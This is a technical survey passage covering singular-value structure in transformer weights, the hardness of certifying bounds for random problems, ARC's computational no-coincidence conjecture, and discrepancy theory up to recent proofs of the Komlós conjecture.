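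The number of outliers depends heavily on where one places the edge. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, report an average of 1,519 outliers among the 4,096 singular values of each query matrix in LLaMA-2-7B. Most of these may be an artifact of how they estimate the noise level. For square matrices, they use half the median squared singular value, which for pure noise is only about a third of the correct figure. With that estimate and the standard formula for the edge, about 31% of the singular values of a purely random matrix, or nearly 1,300 of 4,096, would count as outliers.

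When a matrix has a few true outliers, a prover can compute those components exactly and apply a norm bound only to the rest. The proofs about a small transformer later in this report use a related idea.

### Heavy tails

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Martin and Mahoney argue that large modern networks have no clean edge between bulk and outliers, and that the histogram of squared singular values λ falls off as a power law, λ^(−α). They attribute this to strong correlations among the weights and see it as a sign that training has restrained the network in a way that helps it on new data.

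Independent entries can also produce a heavy tail if they are heavy-tailed themselves. If each entry exceeds x in size with probability x^(−a), as in the earlier example, the largest of the n² entries is around n^(2/a), and the operator norm is at least that large. When a is below 4, this outgrows √n, which is why Bai and Yin's theorem needs a finite fourth moment. The classification in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) also has a boundary at a = 4, below which the bulk has no edge, whereas the boundary for a single sum is a = 2.

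Thamm and colleagues dispute the power laws. They tested the upper tails of eight spectra and rejected a power law in six. One borderline case was a layer of VGG19, with a p-value of 0.059, where a power law with an exponential cutoff fitted better. They conclude that the fitted exponent is a rough description of a spectrum and not a real property of its tail. Part of the dispute is about what counts as heavy-tailed, since *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) counts power laws with a cutoff as heavy-tailed and also states that they can describe weight matrices better.

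The exponent α is also hard to measure. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) notes that moving the endpoints of the fit can change α even when the share of the matrix in its largest components hardly changes. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) shows that the ratio of rows to columns distorts comparisons between layers and proposes measuring submatrices of a fixed shape instead.

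With longer training, the power law fits less well. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) followed a language model with a billion parameters and the OLMo 2 design. Its attention matrices started with Marchenko–Pastur spectra and began to develop power-law tails after 20 billion tokens (pieces of text) of training. From 100 billion tokens on, they had isolated outliers and several narrow peaks, which neither law describes. Models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters showed the same kind of structure. The matrices outside attention kept their power-law tails, but the fit became worse as the model improved. Borodin and colleagues conclude that a power-law tail is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. Their data show that the tail appears early in training, but not that a good model needs it.

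Some researchers use the exponent α to judge a network without test data. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), values between 2 and 4 indicate a well-trained layer, lower values indicate overfitting, and higher values indicate too little training. But α is not enough to rank two designs. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares ordinary transformers with versions that replace the usual normalization step with a bounded function. In one comparison, α was below 6, the study's cutoff for a power-law spectrum, in 92.2% of the modified model's layers and 63.6% of the ordinary model's, yet the modified model's loss on held-out text was 27.9% higher.

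### Do the small singular values matter?

If the outlier singular values held everything a network has learned, deleting the smaller ones would do no harm. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues reported that deleting the smaller ones from carefully chosen layers even improved language models' scores on some reasoning and question-answering tests. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) favors the cautious interpretation that the deletion suppresses competing or distracting associations.

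Staats and colleagues, by contrast, found that deleting small singular values can harm a model. They divided the singular values of each matrix in Pythia into ten groups by size and deleted one group at a time from all matrices of a given type. Deleting the largest tenth always made the model much worse at predicting text. In the up- and down-projections, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting groups in the middle.

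Staats and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Accuracy barely fell when they deleted the smallest tenth of BERT's singular values and then fine-tuned the model to answer yes-or-no questions, but it fell sharply when they fine-tuned first and deleted afterwards. They infer that small singular values become important during fine-tuning. But in the first case fine-tuning could also have repaired the damage from the deletion, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

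Dewage and colleagues' deletions also show that the bulk is more than noise. In Mistral-7B, removing everything above their threshold, about a third of the attention matrices' singular values, reduced accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense reasoning, from 81% to 26%, where guessing gives 25%. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing an equally large share from below the threshold reduced HellaSwag accuracy by only 5 points, but accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 46% to 33%. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing about a fifth of the value matrices' singular values, all from below the threshold, reduced MMLU accuracy from 66% to chance.

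Measurements of how fine-tuning changes singular values conflict. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) finds that fine-tuning LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions increases the top singular values and leaves the rest largely unchanged. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) finds changes of at most 0.005, with no concentration among the largest or smallest values, and reports that restoring the old singular values has a negligible effect on performance. Borodin and colleagues similarly found that, after they trained their models further on specialized text, putting the old singular values into the new matrices did not change the models' quality. The singular vectors had changed instead. This is compatible with Staats and colleagues' experiments, because deleting a singular value also deletes the contribution of its vectors.

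A small singular value can also matter because of later operations on the matrix's output. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) studied the last matrix of a language model, which converts the model's internal state into a score for every possible next token. In ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, Xu altered the state along the 5% of directions that this matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average changed the predicted probabilities several times as much.

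This is because a prediction depends mainly on the differences between the scores of a few plausible tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the score of "cup" relative to "glass" can reverse the prediction, while adding the same large amount to every token's score changes nothing. Xu found that the least amplified directions account for a large share of the score difference between the leading tokens. The effect varied between documents. Predictions changed more than they did under random changes in only 47 to 68% of the documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss.

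Replacing this matrix with a simpler one can therefore change the model's answers even when the error is small in norm. To prove that the answers stay the same, a prover must show that the error in the difference between the two leading scores is smaller than the difference itself.

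## Certifying that a random instance is typical

Nearly every 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random signs has an operator norm close to 63, and we can check a particular matrix by computing its largest singular value. Few extreme values of random objects are this easy to check. A union bound can show that almost all instances are typical without giving an efficient way to confirm that a given instance is typical.

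Bandeira, Kunisky and Wein (2019) distinguish search from certification in *Computational Hardness of Certifying Bounds on Constrained PCA Problems*. Given an instance, a search algorithm looks for a point where the quantity is as large as possible, and the value at that point is a lower bound on the maximum. A certification algorithm returns an upper bound on the maximum. It must return a valid bound for every instance, including those that almost never occur at random.

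### Sign vectors and a random symmetric matrix

The main example is a symmetric n × n matrix W whose entries above the diagonal are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n. Its eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Wv = λv, fill the interval from −2 to 2 when n is large. The problem is to maximize xᵀWx, the sum of all the terms Wᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ, over vectors x in which each entry is +1/√n or −1/√n. Physicists know this as the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a disordered magnet.

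The triangle inequality limits the sum to about 0.8√n, or 25 when n = 1,000. Cancellation makes the true maximum far smaller. For a fixed x, the sum is Gaussian with variance 2/n, so it exceeds t with probability at most e^(−nt²/4). There are 2ⁿ sign vectors, and the union bound over all of them tends to zero as n grows for any t above 2√(ln 2), about 1.665. Almost every W therefore has a maximum below 1.67. The maximum converges to about 1.526, the value given by a formula that Giorgio Parisi conjectured and Michel Talagrand proved.

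A simple search method takes the signs of the entries of the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which gives about 1.273. *Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gives an algorithm that, for any ε > 0, reaches at least 1 − ε times the maximum on nearly all W, in a number of operations proportional to n². It builds x in small, nearly perpendicular steps, each of which multiplies W by a vector computed from the earlier steps.

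Montanari's proof relied on an assumption about near-optimal sign vectors. Suppose we draw two sign vectors at random in a way that strongly favors large values of xᵀWx, and measure their overlap, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The assumption, called full replica symmetry breaking, is that the possible overlaps fill an interval starting at 0. Physicists had long believed this, and Lopatto (2026) proved it in *Full replica symmetry breaking in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*. Chen (2026) notes in *FRSB in the SK spin glass* that Lopatto's theorem verifies Montanari's assumption, and extends the theorem to the limit in which only near-optimal vectors count. ChatGPT 5.6 wrote the proofs in Chen's paper.

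The largest eigenvalue λ gives an upper limit, because x has length 1 and so xᵀWx is at most λ for every symmetric matrix W. For a typical W, this limit is about 2, which accounts for nearly all of the cancellation but is still 31% above the true maximum. Trying every sign vector would give the exact maximum, but for n = 1,000 there are 2⁹⁹⁹ of them, even if we count x and −x once. Bandeira and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows at most like a fixed power of n) can certify any fixed bound below 2 for nearly all W. So although we can efficiently find a nearly optimal sign vector, we probably can't efficiently prove that it is nearly optimal.

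### Hiding a solution

The argument for this uses matrices that contain a hidden solution. Suppose we could generate matrices that no efficient test can distinguish from W, but in which some sign vector reaches at least 2 − ε/2. A certification algorithm must be correct for every matrix, so it must return at least 2 − ε/2 for these. If an efficient certification algorithm returned 2 − ε or less for ordinary matrices, its output would distinguish the two kinds, which contradicts the assumption.

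The difficulty is hiding the solution. Adding (2 − ε/2)xxᵀ to W gives the sign vector x the required value, but the added term is easy to detect. Its strength is about 2, and at this scale any strength above 1 produces an outlier eigenvalue, here near 2 + 1/2 = 2.5. Bandeira and colleagues instead leave the eigenvalues unchanged and rotate the eigenvectors so that those with eigenvalues near 2 span a subspace containing a random sign vector.

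A test must then detect that this subspace, with δn dimensions for some small δ, contains a sign vector. Equivalently, given (1 − δ)n random vectors, it must determine whether some sign vector is perpendicular to all of them. Some directions are always perpendicular to all of them, because there are fewer vectors than dimensions, so finding such a direction is not evidence of a sign vector. The test must detect that one of these directions has entries of equal absolute value.

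Bandeira and colleagues showed that tests based on low-degree polynomials fail, but did not prove that every efficient test fails. Such a test computes a polynomial f of the data. Its advantage is the difference between f's averages on the two kinds of instance, divided by f's standard deviation on ordinary instances. Many familiar tests have this form. For example, the sum of the 32nd powers of W's eigenvalues is a polynomial of degree 32 in its entries. With n = 1,000, an eigenvalue at 2.5 raises this sum from about 40 billion to several trillion. Detecting an outlier this way requires a degree that grows only like log n.

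In 2018, Samuel Hopkins conjectured that such polynomials are as good as any efficient test for a broad class of problems. His low-degree conjecture covers problems that treat their coordinates symmetrically and have data corrupted by random noise. For these problems, no efficient test should succeed if the advantage stays bounded up to a degree slightly above log n. The hardness result for certifying 2 − ε relies on a version of this conjecture.

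There is also an unconditional result, for a large family of certificates. A sum-of-squares certificate of degree D proves that xᵀWx ≤ c by writing c − xᵀWx as a sum of squares of polynomials of degree at most D/2, with the help of the equations xᵢ² = 1/n. The eigenvalue bound is a certificate of degree 2. If v₁, …, vₙ are perpendicular unit eigenvectors with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ, then every sign vector x satisfies

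λ − xᵀWx = (λ − λ₁)(v₁·x)² + … + (λ − λₙ)(vₙ·x)²,

and no term on the right is negative. Higher degrees allow more elaborate arguments, but finding a certificate of degree D takes time of roughly n^D.

Ghosh, Jeronimo and colleagues (2020), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Sherrington-Kirkpatrick via Planted Affine Planes*, proved that even sum-of-squares certificates of degree n^δ, for some fixed δ > 0, cannot certify a bound noticeably below 2 for nearly all W. They constructed fictitious averages, one for each polynomial in x of degree up to n^δ. These averages are consistent with each other, give every square a non-negative value, and give xᵀWx a value close to 2. No real distribution over sign vectors has such averages, but a sum-of-squares certificate of that degree cannot rule them out. Ghosh and colleagues also mention a heuristic argument that the failure continues up to degree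 n/log n, where the running time is exponential in n and trying every sign vector is no slower.

### Tensors, where the exponent is lost

The eigenvalue certificate is too large by only a constant factor, but with three indices instead of two, that factor grows with n. Let T be an n × n × n array of random signs, an order-3 tensor, and define its norm as the largest value of the sum of Tᵢⱼₖxᵢyⱼzₖ over all i, j and k, where x, y and z are unit vectors.

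The norm of a typical T is within a constant factor of √n. The upper bound has the same proof as for random matrices, because adding a third net for z raises the number of combinations only to 729ⁿ, which keeps the bound proportional to √n. The norm is also at least √n, because when y and z are coordinate vectors, the sum is the inner product of x with a vector of n signs, which has length √n.

To certify a bound for a particular T, we can flatten it into an n × n² matrix by treating each pair (j, k) as one index. The operator norm of this matrix is easy to compute and is about n. This bound is too large because it is a maximum over all unit vectors with n² entries, while the tensor's norm uses only those of the form yⱼzₖ.

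A better certificate removes z first. For fixed x and y, the best z gives the length of a vector whose k-th entry is the sum of Tᵢⱼₖxᵢyⱼ over i and j. The square of this length is

the sum of xᵢxᵢ′yⱼyⱼ′Mᵢᵢ′,ⱼⱼ′ over i, i′, j and j′,

where Mᵢᵢ′,ⱼⱼ′ is the sum of the n products TᵢⱼₖTᵢ′ⱼ′ₖ over k. When i = i′ and j = j′, every product is 1, and together these terms contribute exactly n. The remaining entries of M are sums of n random signs, of size about √n, and form an n² × n² matrix. Apart from logarithmic factors, its operator norm is what independent entries of that size would give, √n · √(n²) = n^(3/2). The squared length is therefore at most about n^(3/2), and the norm of T at most about n^(3/4).

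The gain comes from cancellation among the n terms in each entry of M, which flattening does not use. No efficient method with a smaller exponent is known. Bandeira and colleagues list the norm of random tensors among the problems where sum-of-squares lower bounds suggest that certification is hard. If n becomes 16 times as large, the true norm grows by a factor of 4, the better certificate by 8, and the flattening bound by 16.

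### Refuting random 3-SAT

The same exponents appear in a problem from logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of m clauses such as "a or not b or c", each containing three literals (variables or their negations). A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its n variables makes every clause true. Refuting a formula means certifying that no assignment does this.

In a random formula, a fixed assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of assignments that satisfy the whole formula is 2ⁿ(7/8)^m. This number tends to zero once m is larger than about 5.2n. With 10,000 variables and 60,000 clauses, the probability that a random formula is satisfiable is below 10⁻⁴⁶⁹. But Bandeira and colleagues note that sum-of-squares lower bounds suggest that proving a random formula unsatisfiable is computationally hard unless m is much larger than n^(3/2), which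 is a million for 10,000 variables. Finding a nearly optimal assignment is trivial when m is much larger than n, because even the best assignment satisfies only slightly more than 7/8 of the clauses, and a random assignment does about as well.

The threshold n^(3/2) matches the tensor certificate. If true is +1 and false is −1, the number of satisfied clauses equals 7m/8 plus a few sums of signs. The hardest of these to bound adds up m terms of the form ±xᵢxⱼxₖ, which define a random tensor with m nonzero entries. The typical entry is smaller than in a full sign tensor, by a factor of √(m/n³). Each of the three sign vectors has length √n instead of 1, which increases the sum by n^(3/2). Together, these two changes multiply every bound on the norm by √m. A refutation needs the result to be well below m, so m must be larger than the square of the norm bound:

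| Bound | Norm of a random tensor | Clauses needed for refutation |
|---|---|---|
| True size | √n | n |
| Best known efficient certificate | n^(3/4) | n^(3/2) |
| Flattening | n | n² |
| Frobenius norm | n^(3/2) | n³ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

### How reliable the evidence is

Nobody can yet prove that every efficient algorithm fails at these tasks. Such a proof would show P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, an efficient algorithm could compute the exact maximum of xᵀWx. The evidence therefore consists of theorems about restricted classes of algorithms, which leaves open how often algorithms outside those classes succeed.

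A hidden solution to 3-SAT can be easy to detect even when low-degree polynomials miss it. Fix an assignment and keep only clauses in which it makes one or three of the literals true. The assignment satisfies every clause, but the values of any two literals in a clause are still independent, as with the parities of coin tosses, and low-degree polynomials cannot detect the hidden solution. However, each clause gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, quickly detects that the equations have a solution. Gaussian elimination stops working if a small fraction of the equations are wrong, which is why Hopkins's conjecture requires noise.

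Despite this requirement, Holmgren and Wein (2020), in *Counterexamples to the Low-Degree Conjecture*, refuted Hopkins's version of the conjecture for real-valued data by exploiting the particular kind of noise that version used. They proposed a repair and also showed that the conjecture fails without its symmetry condition.

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample that satisfies all the conditions. In the more general form of Hopkins's idea, if polynomial tests of degree up to D fail, then any test needs time of roughly n^D. The counterexample hides the values of a polynomial in a random graph, so that the advantage is exactly zero up to a degree of nearly n. The general form then predicts nearly exponential time, but an algorithm for recovering polynomials from noisy values detects the hidden structure in time n^(O(log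 n)).

This running time grows faster than any fixed power of n, so the original conjecture, about polynomial-time tests, remained open. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved it with help from ChatGPT models. Mao's random graph gives each vertex a hidden list of bits, which are the values of certain low-degree polynomials at a hidden point. A random rule then combines the lists of two vertices to decide whether an edge joins them. Any set of at most (log n)^C edges, where the constant C can be as large as we like, is distributed exactly like independent coin flips, so polynomials up to that degree have no advantage.

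To detect the structure, Mao's test picks about √n vertices and records which of a few reference vertices each one is connected to. It multiplies these bits in small groups, and the products for each vertex form a column of a matrix. The test then checks whether the columns are linearly independent. In an ordinary random graph, they nearly always are. In the structured graph, each product is again a polynomial of fairly low degree in the hidden points, and there are too few such polynomials for the columns to be independent. If the noise is weak enough, it leaves enough columns unchanged that they are still dependent. The test takes time proportional to n², the size of the input.

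*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) comes closer to 3-SAT. It constructs systems of noisy equations modulo 2 that are exponentially hard according to low-degree predictions, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm that solves them. These systems lack the symmetry that Hopkins required.

These results weaken the case for 2 − ε without overturning it. The construction of Buhai and colleagues gives a polynomial-time counterexample for rectangular data. They point out that researchers often apply the low-degree method to data of this kind, such as the (1 − δ)n random vectors in the argument of Bandeira and colleagues. But most of the counterexamples contain algebraic structure put there for a special algorithm to find, and nobody has found such structure in the rotated matrices. Buhai and colleagues also built a pair of matrix distributions that the largest eigenvalue can distinguish but low-degree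 polynomials can't. The eigenvalue test does not work here, because the rotation leaves every eigenvalue unchanged. The theorem of Ghosh and colleagues does not depend on the conjecture.

Researchers still use the method. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026) calls the conjecture's rigorous implications "somewhat limited" but treats it as a heuristic for natural problems. *Strong Refutation of Random Ordering CSPs* (2026) does the same and adds that the range of problems the conjecture covers is not fully understood. Mao proposes excluding algebraic structure that remains detectable after noise, but finding a natural condition for this is an open problem.

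### Coincidences that should have an explanation

Almost every W has no sign vector above 1.6, but there is probably no short certificate of this. Such vectors are expected to be absent by chance alone, so there may be nothing in W that a certificate could use. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to explain the behavior of neural networks, conjectures that the situation is different when an absence would be almost impossible by chance. Eric Neyman stated the conjecture in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) as a formal version of Gowers's view that surprising mathematical facts hold for a reason.

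The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which map 3n bits to 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros, and if the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of their outputs ends in n zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance of P is about e^(−2ⁿ). For n = 20, about a million of the trillion inputs ending in 20 zeros should give outputs that also end in 20 zeros, and the chance that none does is about 10^(−455,000).

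Some circuits nevertheless have the property. One that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and anyone who sees its wiring knows why P holds. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason that a computer can check. More precisely, there is a polynomial-time verifier that takes a circuit and an advice string, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, the verifier accepts some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of the circuit;
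- for 99% of random reversible circuits, it accepts no advice string.

The advice is weaker than a proof, because the verifier may accept some circuits that do not have P. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n has P with probability about 1/e, or 37%, because only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part matter. Some of these circuits have P by luck, so the verifier has to treat the unchanged bits as sufficient reason to accept a circuit, even though most of these circuits do not have P.

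If the second condition covered every circuit without P instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC, like most complexity theorists, thinks is false. NP = coNP would mean that whenever no input to a circuit has some easily checked property, there is a short proof that none does. To see the connection, note that any ordinary circuit with n input bits and one output bit can be turned into a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits alone when the ordinary circuit outputs 1 and flips them when it outputs 0. The reversible circuit has property P exactly when the ordinary one never outputs 1, so deciding P is at least as hard as proving that an arbitrary formula is unsatisfiable.

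ARC tried simpler settings first. In one, the surprising property was that a circuit with one output bit always outputs 1. A verifier can test a few random inputs in this case and needs no advice. In another, the surprising property was that a random graph has many triangles. The resulting principle was true, but ARC considered the setting too simple to be informative.

In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one critic calls the informal principle almost certainly false, because some true statements have only astronomically long proofs and many facts about simple programs may have no explanation shorter than running the program. ARC replies that a reason need not be a proof. The critic answers that any fixed system of heuristic arguments will have similar gaps.

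Jacob Hilton of ARC responds by counting the coincidences to expect by chance. Ten bits can specify about 1,000 possible events. If each has a 1% chance, about ten will happen, and none of them requires an explanation. The principle applies only when there are too few candidates to expect even one success. For n = 20, ARC's suggested model of a random circuit allows fewer than 10^70,000 circuits, so a property with probability 10^(−455,000) should not occur by chance in any of them. This is a good argument that circuits with P have some special structure, but it does not show that the structure has a short description or that a single verifier could recognize every kind of structure.

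Experiments give limited support. Neyman reports that small circuits drawn at random from those with property P have very obvious structure. But small circuits have little room for complicated structure, so this is weak evidence about large ones.

Other objections concern the conjecture's exact statement. The 99% is arbitrary, and ARC suspects that the conjecture would also hold with an exponentially small fraction of exceptions. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, under an additional assumption, a slightly weaker form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions. The conjecture also depends on how the random circuits are drawn. A commenter notes that if every gate is a Toffoli gate, which flips one bit when two others are both 1, the all-zeros input always gives the all-zeros output. No such circuit has P, so a verifier that rejects everything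 satisfies both conditions. ARC's suggested model avoids this by drawing each gate from all the reversible functions of three bits.

ARC says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. Neyman expects that, even if it is true, it probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has P purely by chance.

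The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in the conjecture because of trained neural networks, which predict their training data far better than random networks do. If surprising behavior always has a short explanation, this performance should have one too, although the explanation may be unreadable to humans and may have to take some facts as given, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a move to the more concrete goal of learning more about a network's outputs than random sampling reveals.

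## Signs chosen on purpose: discrepancy theory

Discrepancy theory studies how small we can keep many sums at the same time when we choose the signs ourselves. Bansal and Nikolov (2026), in *Discrepancy Theory*, start from n points and a list of sets of those points. A coloring gives each point the value +1 or −1, and the total of a set is the sum of its points' values. The discrepancy of a coloring is the largest absolute value of these totals, and the discrepancy of the set system is the smallest discrepancy that any coloring achieves.

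A single set is easy to balance, because we can alternate the colors of its points. When many sets overlap, recoloring a point to help one set may unbalance another. We can write the problem as a matrix A with one row per set and one column per point. The totals are the entries of Ax, where x is the coloring. For sets, an entry of A is 1 if the point is in the set and 0 if it isn't, but most of the theory allows any entries between −1 and 1.

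For n points and n sets, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that some coloring has discrepancy at most about √(2n ln(2n)), which is about 445 when n = 10,000.

### Why better colorings should exist

For a random 1,024 × 1,024 sign matrix, √n is 32. A given coloring keeps any one total below 32 in absolute value with probability about 0.67, and all 1,024 totals with probability about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, so we would never find such a coloring by tossing coins. But there are about 10³⁰⁸ colorings, so we should expect roughly 10¹²⁸ of them to succeed.

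This count is an average over random matrices, so a particular matrix could be an exception. Joel Spencer proved in 1985 that every n × n matrix with entries between −1 and 1 has a coloring with all totals at most 6√n in absolute value. The logarithm in the random-coloring bound is therefore unnecessary when the coloring is chosen well.

### The partial-coloring proof

Spencer's proof colors a fixed fraction of the points at a time. For the first batch, it divides the number line into intervals of width 6√n, with one centered at zero, and records which interval contains each of a coloring's n totals. By Hoeffding's inequality, the total of a random coloring falls outside the central interval with probability at most 2e^(−4.5), or about 2%. Each entry is therefore highly predictable, with an entropy (average information) below 0.2 bits, so the whole record has an entropy of at most n/5 bits.

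A random quantity with entropy of at most n/5 bits takes some value with probability at least 2^(−n/5). So at least 2^(4n/5) of the 2ⁿ colorings share a record. Bansal and Nikolov show that fewer than 2^(n/2) colorings differ from a given one on at most n/10 points. Therefore two colorings x and x′ with this record must differ on more than n/10 points.

Half their difference, (x − x′)/2, is 0 where the two colorings agree and +1 or −1 where they differ, so it colors more than a tenth of the points. Each of its totals is half the difference between two numbers in the same interval, which is at most 3√n.

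We then repeat the argument on the uncolored points. When r points remain, there are still n sets, so the intervals must be somewhat wider relative to √r. The round adds at most a constant times √(r log(2n/r)) to each total. Since r shrinks by at least a tenth in every round, these contributions add up to at most a constant times √n.

The union bound needs a coloring in which no total is large. Here x and x′ may both have large totals, because those totals nearly cancel in the difference x − x′. The proof shows that a coloring exists but gives no practical way to find it, because x and x′ come from an exponentially long list.

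### How large the constant is

The crude choices above give a constant of several dozen. Even Spencer's bound of 6√n improves on the random-coloring bound of √(2n ln(2n)) only above about 33 million points. For 10,000 points, 6√n is 600, while the random-coloring bound is 445.

Pesenti and Vladu (2022), in *Discrepancy Minimization via Regularization*, lowered the constant to 4.1 with an efficient algorithm, and *A Complex Analogue of Spencer's Six Standard Deviations Theorem* (2026) credits them with 3.675. The best bound is now 2.9992√n + 4, from *Three Standard Deviations Suffice While One Does Not* by Reis and Song (2026). It is lower than the random-coloring bound once there are about 135 points, and for 10,000 points it guarantees a discrepancy of at most 304.

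Reis and Song also cover the case where there are more sets than points. For 10,000 points and a million sets, their bound is about 482 and the bound for random signs is about 539, so most of the advantage is gone. Their proof gives each fractional coloring a penalty that rises steeply as any total approaches its limit, and shows that a coloring with the smallest penalty consists almost entirely of +1s and −1s. They give no efficient way to find such a coloring.

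### Hadamard matrices: a limit on choice

Some matrices, including Hadamard matrices, have no coloring with all totals below √n. A Hadamard matrix is an n × n sign matrix whose columns are perpendicular, such as the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). We can repeatedly double its size by arranging four copies in a square and reversing the signs in one.

The columns of H are perpendicular and have length √n, so the cross terms in ‖Hx‖² vanish for every coloring x, and ‖Hx‖² = n · n = n². The squares of the n totals then average n, so at least one total has size √n or more. Going by the count for random matrices, we would expect 10¹²⁸ colorings with all totals smaller than 32 in size when n = 1,024, but a Hadamard matrix has none.

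The same limit, up to a constant, applies to sets. We can choose H so that its first row is all ones, and take each set to be the points where one row has +1. A row's total is then twice its set's total minus the total of all the points. If every set had a total below √n/3, every row would have a total below √n, which is impossible.

An adversary can make one known total much larger than √n. If the coloring is a row of H, that row's total is n, the triangle-inequality bound, and all the other totals are zero because the rows are perpendicular.

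Reis and Song raised the lower bound from √n to 1.0000002√n by replacing about one in four million columns of a large Hadamard matrix with random signs. This was the first improvement since 1978. Daniel Spielman conjectured that 2√n is always enough. The largest known ratio to √n is 5/√8, or about 1.77, for a matrix with eight rows and columns.

### The Beck–Fiala and Komlós conjectures

Spencer's bound depends on the number of points, but we can do better if each point belongs to only a few sets. József Beck and Tibor Fiala proved in 1981 that if each point is in at most t sets, some coloring has discrepancy at most 2t − 1, however many points and sets there are.

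Their proof starts with every color at zero and lets the colors take fractional values until they reach +1 or −1. Suppose k points are still fractional. Each is in at most t sets, so fewer than k sets contain more than t of them. Keeping the totals of these large sets fixed gives fewer than k linear equations in k unknowns, so we can move the fractional colors along some line without changing those totals. We do this until a color reaches +1 or −1, then fix that color and repeat. A set's total stays at zero until at most t of its points are fractional. After that, each of these points changes by less than 2, so the final total is less than 2t in absolute value and, being an integer, at most 2t − 1.

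Beck and Fiala conjectured that the true bound is a constant times √t. In the early 1980s, János Komlós made the more general conjecture that any vectors v₁, …, vₙ of length at most 1, in any number of dimensions, can be given signs so that every coordinate of ±v₁ ± … ± vₙ is at most a fixed constant C in size. This would imply the Beck–Fiala conjecture, because a point in t sets corresponds to a vector with t ones, which has length √t. It would also imply Spencer's theorem, because the columns of a sign matrix have length √n.

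Random signs can be far from the best choice. With 10,000 copies of the same unit vector, they typically give a sum of length about 100, but alternating signs give zero.

Wojciech Banaszczyk proved a bound proportional to √(log n) in the 1990s. Hajela had conjectured in 1988 that some vectors force a value that large. Hollom (2026) explains the reasoning in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*. If the vectors are the columns of a random rotation matrix, each fixed choice of signs gives coordinates that behave like Gaussians with variance 1, and the largest of d such coordinates is around √(2 ln d). But this is the typical size for one choice of signs, and another of the 2ⁿ choices may give a smaller maximum.

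In 2025 Bansal and Haotian Jiang made the first improvement on Banaszczyk's bound. Their bound, which refutes Hajela's conjecture, is of order (log n)^(1/4)(log log n)^(7/4) in *An Exposition of the Õ(log^{1/4} n) Bound for the Komlós Problem* (Bansal and Jiang, 2026).

Both the Komlós and the Beck–Fiala conjectures are now settled. *Vector Balancing via Directional Total Variation* (Guo, Fang and Lu, 2026) proved the Komlós conjecture in September with C = 3√(2π), about 7.52. An AI system, the Odin Automatic AI Research Agent, found the proof. Within weeks, *Tighter bounds on Komlós discrepancy* (Akbas and Sra, 2026) reduced the constant to 6.9013. Dmitriy Kunisky had earlier shown that no constant below 1 + √2, about 2.41, can work. For Beck–Fiala, the new bound of 6.9013√t is smaller than 2t − 1 for t ≥ 13. At t = 100, it is about 69 instead of 199.

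### How the Komlós proof works

The shortest proof is in *An elementary proof of the Komlós conjecture* by Karingula and Lovett (2026), which gives C = 36 and has since been formalized in the proof-checking language Lean. The proof shows that some probability distribution inside the cube [−36, 36]^d has a signed sum of the vectors as its mean. The mean of a distribution inside a cube is also in the cube, so every coordinate of that signed sum is at most 36 in absolute value.

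The starting distribution P has mean zero and is spread out enough that shifting it by any 6vᵢ leaves at least two thirds of its mass overlapping the original. To add the last vector v to the mean with some sign, Karingula and Lovett first split P into two levels. Each position x has two possible parents, x + 3v and x − 3v. They put half the larger parent's mass at x on level 0 and half the smaller parent's mass at x on level 1. If a position has positive mass on level 1, both its parents therefore have positive mass under P. The overlap condition ensures that level 1 contains at least a third of the total mass.

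The next step is to treat the level as an extra coordinate and apply the same method to the remaining vectors. This is possible because splitting does not reduce the overlap in the other directions. The result is a new distribution on the two levels whose mean, apart from the level coordinate, is a signed sum of the other vectors. The mean of the level coordinate is unchanged, so at least a third of the mass is still on level 1.

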